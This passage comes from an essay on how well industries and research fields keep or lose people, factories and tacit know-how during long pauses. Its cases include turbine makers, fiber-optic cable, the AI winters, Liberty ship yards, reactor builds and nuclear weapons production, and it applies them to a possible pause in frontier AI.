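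Use of the plants rose slowly. The most efficient kind, combined-cycle plants, ran at about a third of their maximum output in 2003 and about 56 percent in 2015, after shale drilling had made gas cheap again and many coal plants had closed. If plants built for AI followed the same pattern, a developer who returned after a three-year pause would find plenty of spare power. After 12 years, the plants would still be running, but other customers would be using much of their output.

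### Why turbine makers were slow to expand

The factories that made the turbines recovered much more slowly than the plants. Orders collapsed after 2002, and even in 2025, when they passed 100 gigawatts worldwide, they were still below the peak of the early 2000s (Luckow's *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (2026)). Shortly before the pandemic, they were about a third of the 2025 level (S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026)).

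Meanwhile, the turbine makers had misjudged demand again. GE bought the power business of its French competitor Alstom in 2015, shortly before orders for large turbines dropped. In late 2017 GE announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division, and Siemens announced 6,900, mostly in its power businesses.

*Gas Turbine Manufacturers Gun Shy about Increasing Production* (2025), a blog post that collects reports from Reuters and Heatmap, links the current shortage to these two busts. The manufacturers had overbuilt twice, so they were slow to add capacity when data centers began ordering turbines. *Gas turbines*, by the newsletter writer abhayterminal, puts the market share of the three largest companies at 87 percent, so their caution affects almost every buyer. They have since started to expand, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028.

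Caution is only part of the explanation, because almost no manufacturer could have tripled its output within a few years. The busts had also left turbine makers with fewer trained workers and suppliers to expand with. A long AI pause could cause a third bust. The makers would probably finish their current expansions while they worked through the backlog, then cancel further expansions. After the pause, the country could have more power plants than before, but developers could still wait many years for a new turbine.

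### The fiber-optic glut

The telecommunications industry had a similar bust at about the same time. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies laid a great deal of fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was actually doubling about once a year. They also put many spare strands in each cable, since digging a trench costs far more than the fiber that goes into it. By estimates from 2001 and 2002, only about 3 to 5 percent of American long-distance fiber was in use.

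Most of the builders ran out of money, and other companies bought their networks for very little. In 2005 VSNL, an Indian company in the Tata group, paid $130 million for an undersea network that Tyco had built for about $3 billion. Level 3, an American carrier, bought several failed or struggling competitors. Google began buying unused fiber around the same time.

Online video and cloud computing put much of the cable to use over the next ten years or so. Some strands stayed unused because engineers had learned to send far more data through each one. The cable stayed useful, but the electronics at its ends became obsolete, and buyers often replaced them. In a data center, the building and grid connection are like the cable, and the chips are like the electronics.

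Few carriers needed more fiber for several years, and world sales fell by about half after 2001. Corning, the leading manufacturer, mothballed its large plant in Concord, North Carolina, in 2002 and reopened it later in the decade, when demand had recovered. Corning could reopen it because it had kept the plant in working order and was still making fiber elsewhere.

Network equipment makers lost much of their research capacity. Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut its research and development spending from about $3.5 billion in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. In 2008, after Lucent had merged with Alcatel, *Nature* reported that Bell Labs had only four scientists left in basic physics.

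Work closer to a product did better. The Canadian company Nortel also laid off most of its employees, but it kept a smaller optical research group in Ottawa that developed a way to send several times as much data through existing fiber. After Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, its American competitor Ciena bought the optical business for about $770 million and hired about 2,000 of its employees.

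## AI researchers after the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, in periods researchers call AI winters. The first began in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when the American and British governments cut funding because progress was slow. The second began in 1987, when companies stopped buying a new generation of AI products. No government banned the research in either winter, so researchers could continue if they found funding. Their careers are some of the best evidence on how long a field can go without money before it loses the people it needs to restart.

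### Machine translation after 1966

By 1965 the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, largely in the hope of reading Russian scientific papers. A review committee called ALPAC then found that human translators did the job better and for less money. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) says that the committee's report, the National Research Council's *Language and Machines* (1966), ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. It adds that for years an interest in the subject was "something to keep quiet about". Hutchins's later history, *Machine Translation*, says that most funding ended for a decade and that research revived in the 1980s. Both accounts may be right, because Japan and the European Community were paying for large translation projects by the early 1980s, before the United States was.

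Some of the work continued under another name. ALPAC had recommended more basic research on language and computers, and in 1968 the researchers' professional society dropped "machine translation" from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics. The same year Peter Toma, who had worked on a translation project at Georgetown University, founded the company Systran. The US Air Force was soon using its software, so one customer with a practical need kept some machine translation work going after the research grants ended.

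### What DARPA cut

From the 1960s, the US defense research agency, DARPA, paid for most American AI research. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the military to basic research with a direct and apparent military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, its three main universities, hardly fell, but the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI, the Californian institute that had built the mobile robot Shakey. The council's detailed spending figures begin in 1984, so the total size of the cuts in the 1970s is uncertain.

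The break in funding was clearer in speech recognition. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year program that gave $3 million a year to five main groups and a few smaller ones, and it planned to fund a second five years. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the program's goals and may have exceeded them, but DARPA and the researchers had not fully agreed in advance how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's managers judged the program a failure, and the agency canceled the second five years. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

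James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech recognition as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, spent the funding gap in industry. They joined IBM in 1975, moved to a subsidiary of Exxon in 1979, and founded Dragon Systems in 1982, when Exxon was giving up on speech. Dragon won its first DARPA contract in 1986 and released a program that could take ordinary dictation in 1997. Few people start a successful company after their employer closes their research group, so the Bakers' career is evidence only that it was possible to keep working on speech recognition through the cuts.

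### The Lighthill report and emigration from Britain

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding which AI projects to support, and Lighthill said he was new to the field. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought the robotics meant to connect them had achieved little. The council published his criticisms with replies from four scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

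*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) examines the Lighthill report's reputation as a cause of the slowdown that followed. In Edinburgh, home of Britain's largest AI group, work stopped on a robot that could assemble a toy car, and the university split the group up in 1974. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) is about Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of the group's founders. He suggested the name "cognitive science" in a reply to Lighthill and moved the next year to the University of Sussex to work among psychologists. Others in Edinburgh turned to the theory of programming languages.

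Nobody seems to have counted how many AI researchers left Britain, but the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, listed three of its first 74 Fellows at British institutions when it named them in 1990. Another three who had worked or studied in Edinburgh by the early 1970s were in North America: Patrick Hayes at Xerox, Robin Popplestone at the University of Massachusetts and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. An American society probably overlooked some people who stayed in Britain. The three emigrants also remained in Britain for most of the 1970s, so they may have left more because of the American boom that followed than because of the Lighthill report.

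### The expert-systems bust

The boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosing an infection. Many ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing program, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI and fast computers.

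AAAI (1985) reported that its membership had grown from 3,000 to 6,100 in a year. By 1990 it was about 13,000. AAAI says its 1988 conference drew 5,588 paying visitors and 96 exhibitors. Bruce Buchanan, its treasurer at the time, recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* (2005) that the boom brought the association substantial income.

By then the companies were in trouble. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could soon run the same programs and cost much less. One maker of Lisp machines, LMI, went bankrupt in 1987, and the largest, Symbolics, in 1993. Customers also found that expert systems failed outside a narrow range of problems and were expensive to update. The journalist Harvey Newquist counted more than 300 AI companies that had closed, gone bankrupt or been acquired by the end of 1993. Some of their teams probably survived, since a buyer may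 keep the staff.

AAAI's accounts show what the bust did to its income, after the direct costs of each activity:

| Activity | 1987 | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference exhibits | $380,000 | $386,000 | $11,000 |
| Tutorials | $594,000 | $326,000 | $87,000 |
| Memberships | $319,000 | $324,000 | $306,000 |

Companies stopped paying to show their products and train their staff, but income from members barely changed. Higher dues probably made up for some lost members. Regular dues rose from $25 in 1987 to $40 in 1992, and AAAI (1993) noted that membership had declined for two years. Even so, many of the people who stopped attending the conferences had been customers. Only 22 percent of the visitors in 1988 described themselves as research scientists or academics. Researchers still submitted 926 papers for the 1990 conference (AAAI), compared with about 370 for the 1984 conference.

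Better measures of the workforce are missing. The National Research Council graphs AI dissertations from 1956 to 1995 but does not list the yearly totals. AI Index (2017), a Stanford project that tracks the field, notes that most major AI conferences date from the 1980s, but it could chart attendance only for years with records.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Many histories say that DARPA slashed AI funding in 1987 and 1988, after the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took charge of its computing office. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, show a smaller change:

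| Federal AI funding | 1984 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, basic research | 21.6 | 44 | 36 |
| DARPA, applied research | 56 | 135.5 | 151 |
| All agencies | 105.6 | 257 | 274 |

DARPA cut basic AI research by 18 percent in a year, but its total AI spending rose by 4 percent. A university group could have been badly hurt by losing its grant while defense contractors noticed no cut. The longer decline came later, when DARPA's basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. After about 1990, Strategic Computing became part of a larger government initiative on supercomputers and networks, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology.

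Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had frightened Western governments into spending more on AI, ended in 1992 after ten years and more than 50 billion yen. It produced working parallel computers, but few customers wanted them. Most of its researchers were on loan from companies such as Fujitsu and Hitachi, usually for three or four years. The closure broke up the team but put few people out of work, because most returned to their employers and the end date was known in advance.

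### Jobs in industry and neighboring fields

In 1990, about a fifth of AAAI's Fellows worked for companies. John McDermott, who had developed an expert system for configuring computers while at Carnegie Mellon, worked for the manufacturer that used it. Richard Fikes, who had helped build Shakey's planning software, was at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse. Guy Steele, one of the designers of modern Lisp, was at a supercomputer company that went bankrupt in 1994. He then joined Sun, whose workstations had helped displace Lisp machines, and co-wrote the specification for its new language, Java.

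Industry also adopted AI research without calling it AI. At Microsoft, researchers who had begun their work as students at Stanford built software that inferred when a user needed help, which became the basis of the assistant in Office 97. The number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the rules on patenting algorithms changed. Barbara Grosz, AAAI's president from 1993 to 1995, recalls that the main challenge of those years was finding a path for the field after the boom fell short of expectations (Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*).

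Some researchers left the field entirely. In the late 1980s members of IBM's speech group, including Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, showed that a computer could learn to translate from the statistics of existing translations. In 1993 Brown and Mercer left for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, which they later ran. Their method survived because they had published it and others could take it up.

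### Neural networks

Neural networks, the basis of today's frontier models, lost support mainly to symbolic AI, a rival approach that works with explicit rules. In the 1960s several groups built perceptrons, simple networks that learn from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain simple distinctions. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued in a 1996 history of the controversy that Minsky and Papert only conjectured that networks with more layers would disappoint too. Most researchers and funders nevertheless treated the question as closed. By then, the main laboratories had turned to symbolic AI, which was receiving most of the money.

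Many perceptron researchers had already changed subjects. The learning-machines group at SRI turned to building the robot Shakey. Bernard Widrow at Stanford applied a learning rule similar to the perceptron's to filters that remove noise and echoes from signals. A few small groups kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen's in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima's in Japan and Stephen Grossberg's in Boston.

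Interest in neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams publicized an effective way to train networks with several layers. DARPA began a program on neural networks about three years later, so in this case the funding followed the results. Other methods overtook neural networks again in the late 1990s, and only a few groups kept working on them, including Hinton's in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Yann LeCun's in New York.

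In 2012 Hinton and two students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within months Google paid $44 million for their company, which had three employees and no products. Attendance at NeurIPS, the main conference for neural networks, was expected to reach 13,500 in 2019, more than nine times the 2012 figure, according to infoDOCKET's *Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Releases AI Index 2019 Report* (2019). That is a doubling about every 2.2 years. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* finds that total attendance at large AI conferences grew less than fourfold between 2011 and 2019, so some of the newcomers to NeurIPS probably came from other parts of AI.

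Thousands of people can enter a field within a few years if it pays well and they can learn its methods. People who entered AI after 2012 could learn from published papers, free software and university courses. Frontier labs now publish much less about how they train their largest models, so after a long pause, new staff would depend more on people who had trained such models before.

### How soon a field recovered once money returned

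In 1983 the British government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project with the Alvey program, which spent about £350 million over roughly five years, £200 million of it public money. Most of the money went to chips and software. The AI part was called "intelligent knowledge-based systems", partly because the 1973 Lighthill report had given "artificial intelligence" a bad name.

Alvey had existing expertise to build on. Edinburgh and Sussex still had AI groups. Robert Kowalski had moved from Edinburgh to Imperial College London in 1975 and continued to develop logic programming, the approach Japan chose for its Fifth Generation computers. Michael Brady, one of the three British-based Fellows, came back from MIT to Oxford in 1985. Trained people were scarce at first, and universities created new lectureships and one-year conversion courses. An official evaluation in 1991 concluded that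 Alvey had built a strong research community linking universities with companies, but had not made British companies more competitive.

| Field | Main funding lost | Funding returned | A sign of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, United States | 1976 | 1984 | 1988: a Carnegie Mellon system recognizes 1,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker |
| AI, Britain | 1973 | 1983 | About 1988: a research community working with industry |
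| Machine translation, United States | 1966 | Late 1980s | 1990: IBM publishes its statistical method |
| Neural networks | Late 1960s | Late 1980s | 1986: an effective training method, before the money |

Speech recognition and British AI recovered within about five years of their funding being restored, after gaps of eight and ten years. In both cases some researchers had never stopped working. IBM had paid for speech recognition research throughout the gap, and British universities had kept their permanent staff. None of these fields lost all its researchers, and one that did would probably take longer to recover.

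The dates also depend on what counts as recovery. By 1988 British AI had more people and projects than before the Lighthill report, but many of its best-known researchers were still in North America.

### Stopping a field that works

During the AI winters, people left the field partly because they had stopped believing in it. A pause would stop work that is succeeding and pays extremely well, so researchers would have more reason to wait for the pause to end. They could also find better jobs in the meantime than researchers could during the winters, because companies would still need people to run and adapt existing models.

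During the winters, however, determined researchers could still work on a small scale. Hinton needed only a university post and a modest computer. A cap on large training runs would still allow such work, but the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself. Small groups like those that continued neural network research through the winters might then have to stop, which did not happen in either winter.

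The Superconducting Super Collider is a useful check, because particle physics was not failing when the project ended. The collider, in Texas, was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, but Congress canceled it in October 1993 over its rising cost, after spending about $2 billion. There seems to be no systematic record of what the laboratory's roughly 2,000 employees did next, only individual accounts of people who went to other laboratories, to technology companies around Dallas or to Wall Street.

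Many of the university physicists who had been designing the collider's detectors joined the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which European governments approved in 1994 and the United States agreed to help pay for in 1997. American physicists therefore took part in the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. They kept their skills because another laboratory was building a similar machine. AI researchers would have that option in a national pause but not in a worldwide one.

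### How easily AI researchers move now

AI researchers change employers often. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. At those rates, a three-year pause with no replacement hiring would leave Anthropic with about 72 percent of its staff and OpenAI with about 55 percent. These figures probably overstate the loss to the field, because many people who leave one lab join another. Competing labs would have less reason to recruit them during a pause.

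Whole teams can also move together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Within days, the board agreed to his return. If a lab went bankrupt during a pause, a richer company could probably take over its research group largely intact, as Ciena did with Nortel's optical engineers.

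Keeping researchers would also be cheap compared with keeping their computers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs other than compute and its charge for donations were a little more than half its compute bill, and research salaries were only part of those costs. But much of a researcher's pay is in shares, which could lose value in a pause, and people who have already sold shares for millions of dollars can afford to leave.

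Employers already pay some researchers to stay away from frontier work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain not to join a competitor for up to a year. Some worried that a year was too long to be away from a field that changed so fast. In a worldwide pause the field would change more slowly, so researchers would miss less, but they would still get out of practice at running large training jobs.

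## Lost know-how in reactor building and nuclear weapons work

It's unclear how quickly AI researchers would get out of practice during a pause. The best measurements of lost skill come from factories, but some of the longest breaks on record were in nuclear engineering, where a few countries stopped building reactors or weapon parts for decades before trying to start again.

In such a break, people mostly lose tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that documents do not fully record. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None managed it from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. The blogger kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*,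 gives an older example from the physicist César Hidalgo. Moses Brown, a spinner in New England, had a copy of the latest English machinery but could not use it properly until Samuel Slater, who had worked with the original, arrived from England and repaired it.

### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft plants

In many industries, each doubling of total output cuts the labor needed for the next unit by a steady percentage. The engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the saving for aircraft was about 20 percent. To allow for forgetting, economists let the stock of experience shrink a little each month:

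**experience now = *s* × experience a month ago + units built since**

Here *s* is the share of experience that survives a month. If *s* is 1, no experience is lost, and experience equals the number of units built so far. Researchers look for the value of *s* that best explains how much labor each unit took. They can do this even if production never stopped completely, because if experience fades, a plant will be less productive after a slow period than its total output would suggest.

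In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this method to Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. Sixteen yards built more than 2,500 of them to the same design, and labor per ship fell by 55 percent between December 1941 and December 1944, as Bongers (2017) recounts in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*. Argote and colleagues estimated from the records of 13 yards that *s* was about 0.75. At that rate, only 3.2 percent of a yard's experience would remain after a year without production.

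Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data from the National Archives and found much slower forgetting, possibly none. Hidalgo, as quoted by kingcnut, puts Thompson's estimates at 3 to 6 percent a month, so a yard would keep 48 to 69 percent of its experience after a year.

The estimates differ partly because other things can look like forgetting. Yards also built ships other than Liberty ships, and a yard that switches to an unfamiliar type needs more labor for a while even if its workers have forgotten nothing. Thompson's data made it possible to correct for such changes. An earlier paper, Thompson (1997), *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, raised doubts about whether the productivity gains came from learning. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with the amount of machinery, while quality fell and more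 ships developed dangerous fractures. If a yard gets faster by buying cranes and rushing the welding, it may later slow down without any loss of know-how. A busy yard also makes fuller use of its staff, so productivity will follow recent output even if workers neither learn nor forget.

C. Lanier Benkard's 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner covers a clearer slump in production. Lockheed built 250 of the planes, and Benkard had the labor hours for nearly all of them. Output fell from about 40 a year in the mid-1970s to about 10 a few years later, then recovered. Hours per plane rose during the slump, which an ordinary learning curve cannot explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 61 percent of its experience from one year to the next. Layoffs removed skilled people, and union seniority rules moved many of those who stayed into unfamiliar jobs.

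*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski that disputes this result. Two of them had analyzed costs at Lockheed's competitor McDonnell Douglas. The group's model accounted for assembly-line slowdowns caused by late parts, strikes, and airlines demanding parts from unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. It closely matched the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without needing to include organizational forgetting. They concluded that forgetting mattered less at Lockheed than Benkard had thought, though they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure.

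Kleiner and colleagues also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Strikes are a mild test of how interruptions affect know-how, because managers stayed at work and most strikers came back. A pause that broke up whole teams would be a much harsher test.

The estimates are further apart in terms of experience than in terms of cost. On Wright's curve, a plant that loses half its experience needs 25 percent more labor for its next unit, not twice as much. The table applies that curve to a complete stop:

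| Estimate | Experience left after one year | Extra labor for the next unit | Extra labor after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 | 3% | about 200% | As much as for a first unit |
| Liberty ships, 2007 data, 6% lost a month | 48% | 27% | 105% |
| L-1011 airliner | 61% | 17% | 61% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 data, 3% lost a month | 69% | 12% | 42% |

A rich company could easily absorb the losses in every row but the first. The losses are also extrapolations, because Lockheed kept building throughout its slump and always had someone on the line who had done the job recently.

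How much know-how an organization loses depends heavily on whether its people stay. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated the effect of people leaving ambulance companies from the effect of individuals getting rusty. Both contributed, but departures did about twice as much harm. By contrast, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* analyzed seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. Engineers at such a firm keep drawings and calculations from old projects, which are more useful to them than a finished ship is to a welder. AI research is closer to their work than to shipbuilding. But the firm never stopped working, so we can't learn from its record what a long halt would do.

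### Reactors after a long gap

American, French and Finnish utilities ordered new reactors in the 2000s, after many of the people who had built the previous ones had retired, and all three projects went badly wrong.

| | Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | Flamanville 3, France | Olkiluoto 3, Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's previous reactor begun | Late 1970s | 1991 | 1970s |
| Construction began | 2013 | 2007 | 2005 |
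| Planned opening | 2016 and 2017 | 2012 | 2009 |
| Actual opening | July 2023 and April 2024 | December 2024 | April 2023 |
| Planned cost | about $14 billion | €3.3 billion | about €3.2 billion |
| Final cost | about $35 billion | €13.2 billion before financing | about €11 billion |

In January 2025, France's national audit office put the cost of Flamanville much higher, at €23.7 billion, because it included financing and used 2023 prices.

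Official reviews identified lost skills as one of several causes in all three cases. Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, reviewed Flamanville in 2019 at the French government's request. He found a general loss of skills across the industry, along with an unrealistic budget, poor project management, engineering studies that were far from finished when construction began, and new rules for pressurized equipment. The Finnish nuclear regulator investigated Olkiluoto in 2006, after problems with the concrete foundation and the steel lining of the reactor building. It concluded that the builders had underestimated the detailed design work and had hired subcontractors who did not understand nuclear quality standards.

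The US Department of Energy gave a similar account of Vogtle. Construction began with an incomplete design, untrained workers and inexperienced suppliers. A Louisiana factory that had never made reactor modules delivered them late and with defects. The designer, Westinghouse, also had to rework the building around the reactor because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require protection against aircraft impacts in 2009. Westinghouse had promised a largely fixed price, and its losses drove it into bankruptcy in 2017. The owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned it that year after spending about $9 billion.

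It is often hard to tell which cause explains a particular failure. In 2019 the French regulator ordered EDF, Flamanville's owner, to redo eight welds where steam pipes passed through the reactor building's wall, which EDF expected to cost €1.5 billion. The welds fell short of the standard EDF had promised, partly because the welders' employer had never received the stricter requirement. An experienced project team would probably have caught the omission. Coordinating thousands of contractors is also a skill, and it may fade sooner than welding because welders can practice on other projects.

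Projects that followed longer gaps had smaller overruns, the reverse of what we would expect if lost skills were the main cause. France had the shortest gap and went over budget by a factor of four, while the United States had the longest and went over by a factor of 2.5. Three projects with unrealistic budgets are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that each extra year of a halt adds a predictable amount to the cost of restarting.

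China provides a better comparison, because its companies had been building reactors steadily. They started two reactors of the Flamanville type at Taishan in 2009 and 2010 and had both running in a little over nine years, compared with 17 or more in France and Finland. The basic design was the same, so lost skills probably explain much of the difference, although Taishan's builders could also learn from mistakes at the two earlier sites. The AP1000, the design used at Vogtle, weakens that explanation, because it was unfinished and delayed China's experienced workforce almost as long as the inexperienced one at Vogtle. China's first AP1000, at Sanmen, took more than nine years, and Vogtle 3 took just over ten.

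### Second units and South Korea

Vogtle's second reactor went better than its first in some ways. Workers took about six weeks to bring it up to operating temperature and pressure for testing without fuel, half as long as for the first. American officials have estimated that it cost 20 to 30 percent less to build. It still took as long overall as the first, a little over ten years, partly because managers gave priority to the first and moved crews to it. When the second opened, nobody was building another large reactor in the United States, so most of the newly trained workers left for other industries.

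EDF says it is completing many tasks on the second reactor at Hinkley Point in England 20 to 30 percent faster than on the first. The company helped open a welding school near Flamanville in 2022. Skills do come back with practice, but building one reactor can take ten years.

South Korea never had to relearn how to build reactors, because its state-owned utility has been building them almost continuously since the 1970s, mostly in pairs and to standard designs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus estimated in 2016 that construction costs had fallen by about half between the country's first reactors and those begun around 2008. Many Korean reactors took about five years to build. The cost figures come from the industry, and outsiders have questioned them, but even if doubled they would be far below Vogtle's.

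Later Korean projects were delayed even though the country had kept building reactors. Shin-Hanul 1, begun in 2012, took ten years. During that time, investigators discovered that suppliers were forging safety certificates, regulators became stricter, and the government elected in 2017 wanted to phase out nuclear power. US costs also rose steeply through the 1970s and early 1980s, when companies were building dozens of reactors at once. Practice seems necessary for building reactors cheaply, but it works only where designs and rules stay reasonably stable.

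### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that much of a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge, which is lost when the people who hold it die, and not only on facts that survive on paper. If countries stopped designing and testing weapons and trained no successors to these people, they argued, weapons might in a partial sense become uninvented. They were responding to the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb.

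MacKenzie and Spinardi based this on interviews with designers at the American weapons laboratories and on the history of other countries' programs. Designers told them that new recruits learned judgment from older colleagues and by comparing their predictions with test results. Computer programs did not replace that judgment, because somebody had to know when to trust the output. They also observed that later nuclear powers usually took longer to get a weapon than the wartime Manhattan Project, although they knew it was possible. Britain took about five years after deciding to build one, even though it had sent scientists to work on the American project.

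There are good objections. Most of those countries spent less than the United States had, and obtaining the nuclear material was often a bigger obstacle than design. In the 1960s, the American laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a weapon from public information. In under three years they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible. It was only a paper design, but it suggests that talented newcomers can make up for a good deal of lost experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that a determined state could reinvent what it had lost. A crude weapon would be easier to recreate than a modern warhead, which requires many specialized trades.

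### Fogbank

The best-known case of lost know-how in weapons work involves a classified material code-named Fogbank. Workers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead on American submarine missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories and factories, decided to refurbish the W76 and needed the material again.

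By then the agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) auditors quoted by Fox News in *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*. Engineers at Oak Ridge tried and failed repeatedly over several years to make it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. GAO found in 2009 that the problem had cost $69 million and helped delay the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008.

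Better records would not have been enough. Staff at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, explained in a public account that the original process had depended on something whose importance its operators never recognized. The operators therefore could not have written it down. Modern engineers followed the old procedure more cleanly than the original workers had and got a worse result.

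Some people dispute that the episode shows a loss of expertise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, blamed bad management. The NNSA had identified the material as one of its highest risks and planned for it, but failed to carry out the plan properly. An NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had not lost crucial skills, though he called keeping and training scientists "an ongoing concern". Lost expertise and bad management are compatible explanations. The material was a high risk because the knowledge had been lost, and bad management turned that risk into a year's delay.

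The damage was also limited, because engineers recovered the process and $69 million was a small part of a program that eventually cost several billion dollars. The agency has since faced the same kind of problem with other work. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) lists the revival of dormant production capabilities among the risks to a later warhead, the W80-4.

### Thirty-five years without regular pit production

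A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made more than 1,000 of them a year at its peak. In June 1989 federal agents raided the plant over environmental crimes. Production stopped soon afterward and never resumed there.

Los Alamos took over on a much smaller scale, making about 30 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011 before production stopped again. In 2013 its director halted most work in the plutonium building because of safety lapses, and full operations resumed about three years later. Congress later required the NNSA to be able to make 80 pits a year by 2030, split between Los Alamos and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2024 the agency accepted the first pit of the new series for the stockpile.

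The target of 80 pits a year is still far off. Congress's auditors found in 2023 that the NNSA had no complete schedule or cost estimate for the effort. By 2025 the agency did not expect the Savannah River plant to produce pits until well into the 2030s, and it estimated that the plant alone could cost up to $25 billion. In August 2025 the Energy Department ordered a special review of how the program was being run.

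Lost skill accounts for only part of this. For most of the period the United States did not need new pits, because it was dismantling thousands of warheads. A scientific review in 2006 also found that most existing pits should last at least a century. Plutonium work requires special buildings that are slow and expensive to build, and safety rules have become much stricter since Rocky Flats. The agency kept a small group of trained people at Los Alamos but let its large-scale production capacity disappear. A pause on AI could do the opposite, with the computing clusters staying in place while experienced people gradually leave.

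### Paying to keep skills after 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, before a moratorium. The laboratories then had to vouch for weapons they could no longer test and to train designers who would never see one explode. Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship program in 1993 to solve both problems.

The program gave scientists related work hard enough to maintain their skills. They simulated weapons on some of the world's fastest computers and checked the simulations against old test records. At the former test site in Nevada, they conducted experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Livermore built the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for studying fusion, for about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the first estimate. Los Alamos set up a course in which experienced designers taught younger ones, and both laboratories recorded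 interviews with people about to retire. The laboratories' directors must also report formally every year on whether the weapons still work, so staff always have a deadline that requires them to use these skills.

In the 1990s officials expected the program to cost about $4.5 billion a year, or around $9 billion in today's money. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The NNSA's whole weapons budget has since passed $19 billion a year, but most of that pays for factories and refurbished warheads. Research, simulation and experiments take around $3 billion.

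The laboratories have certified the existing weapons every year, and by that standard the program has worked. It is harder to know whether their younger scientists could design a new type as well as their predecessors did, because nobody has tested a new design. Congress evidently had doubts, since in 2015 it added a separate program to give designers practice at the full process, from first concept to prototype. Stewardship also concentrated on the laboratories, whereas the problems with Fogbank and the pits were in production, where the government had let teams disperse and plants close.

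### What an AI lab could forget

AI labs leave far better records than Oak Ridge did. Their code, settings and measurements are already on computers, and their software keeps old versions automatically. In 2022 Meta published its logbook from training a 175-billion-parameter model. Over about two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and engineers swapped out more than 100 machines. The log also records what they tried when training became unstable, including fixes that failed. A new team with such a log would start with much more information than the engineers who had to recreate Fogbank.

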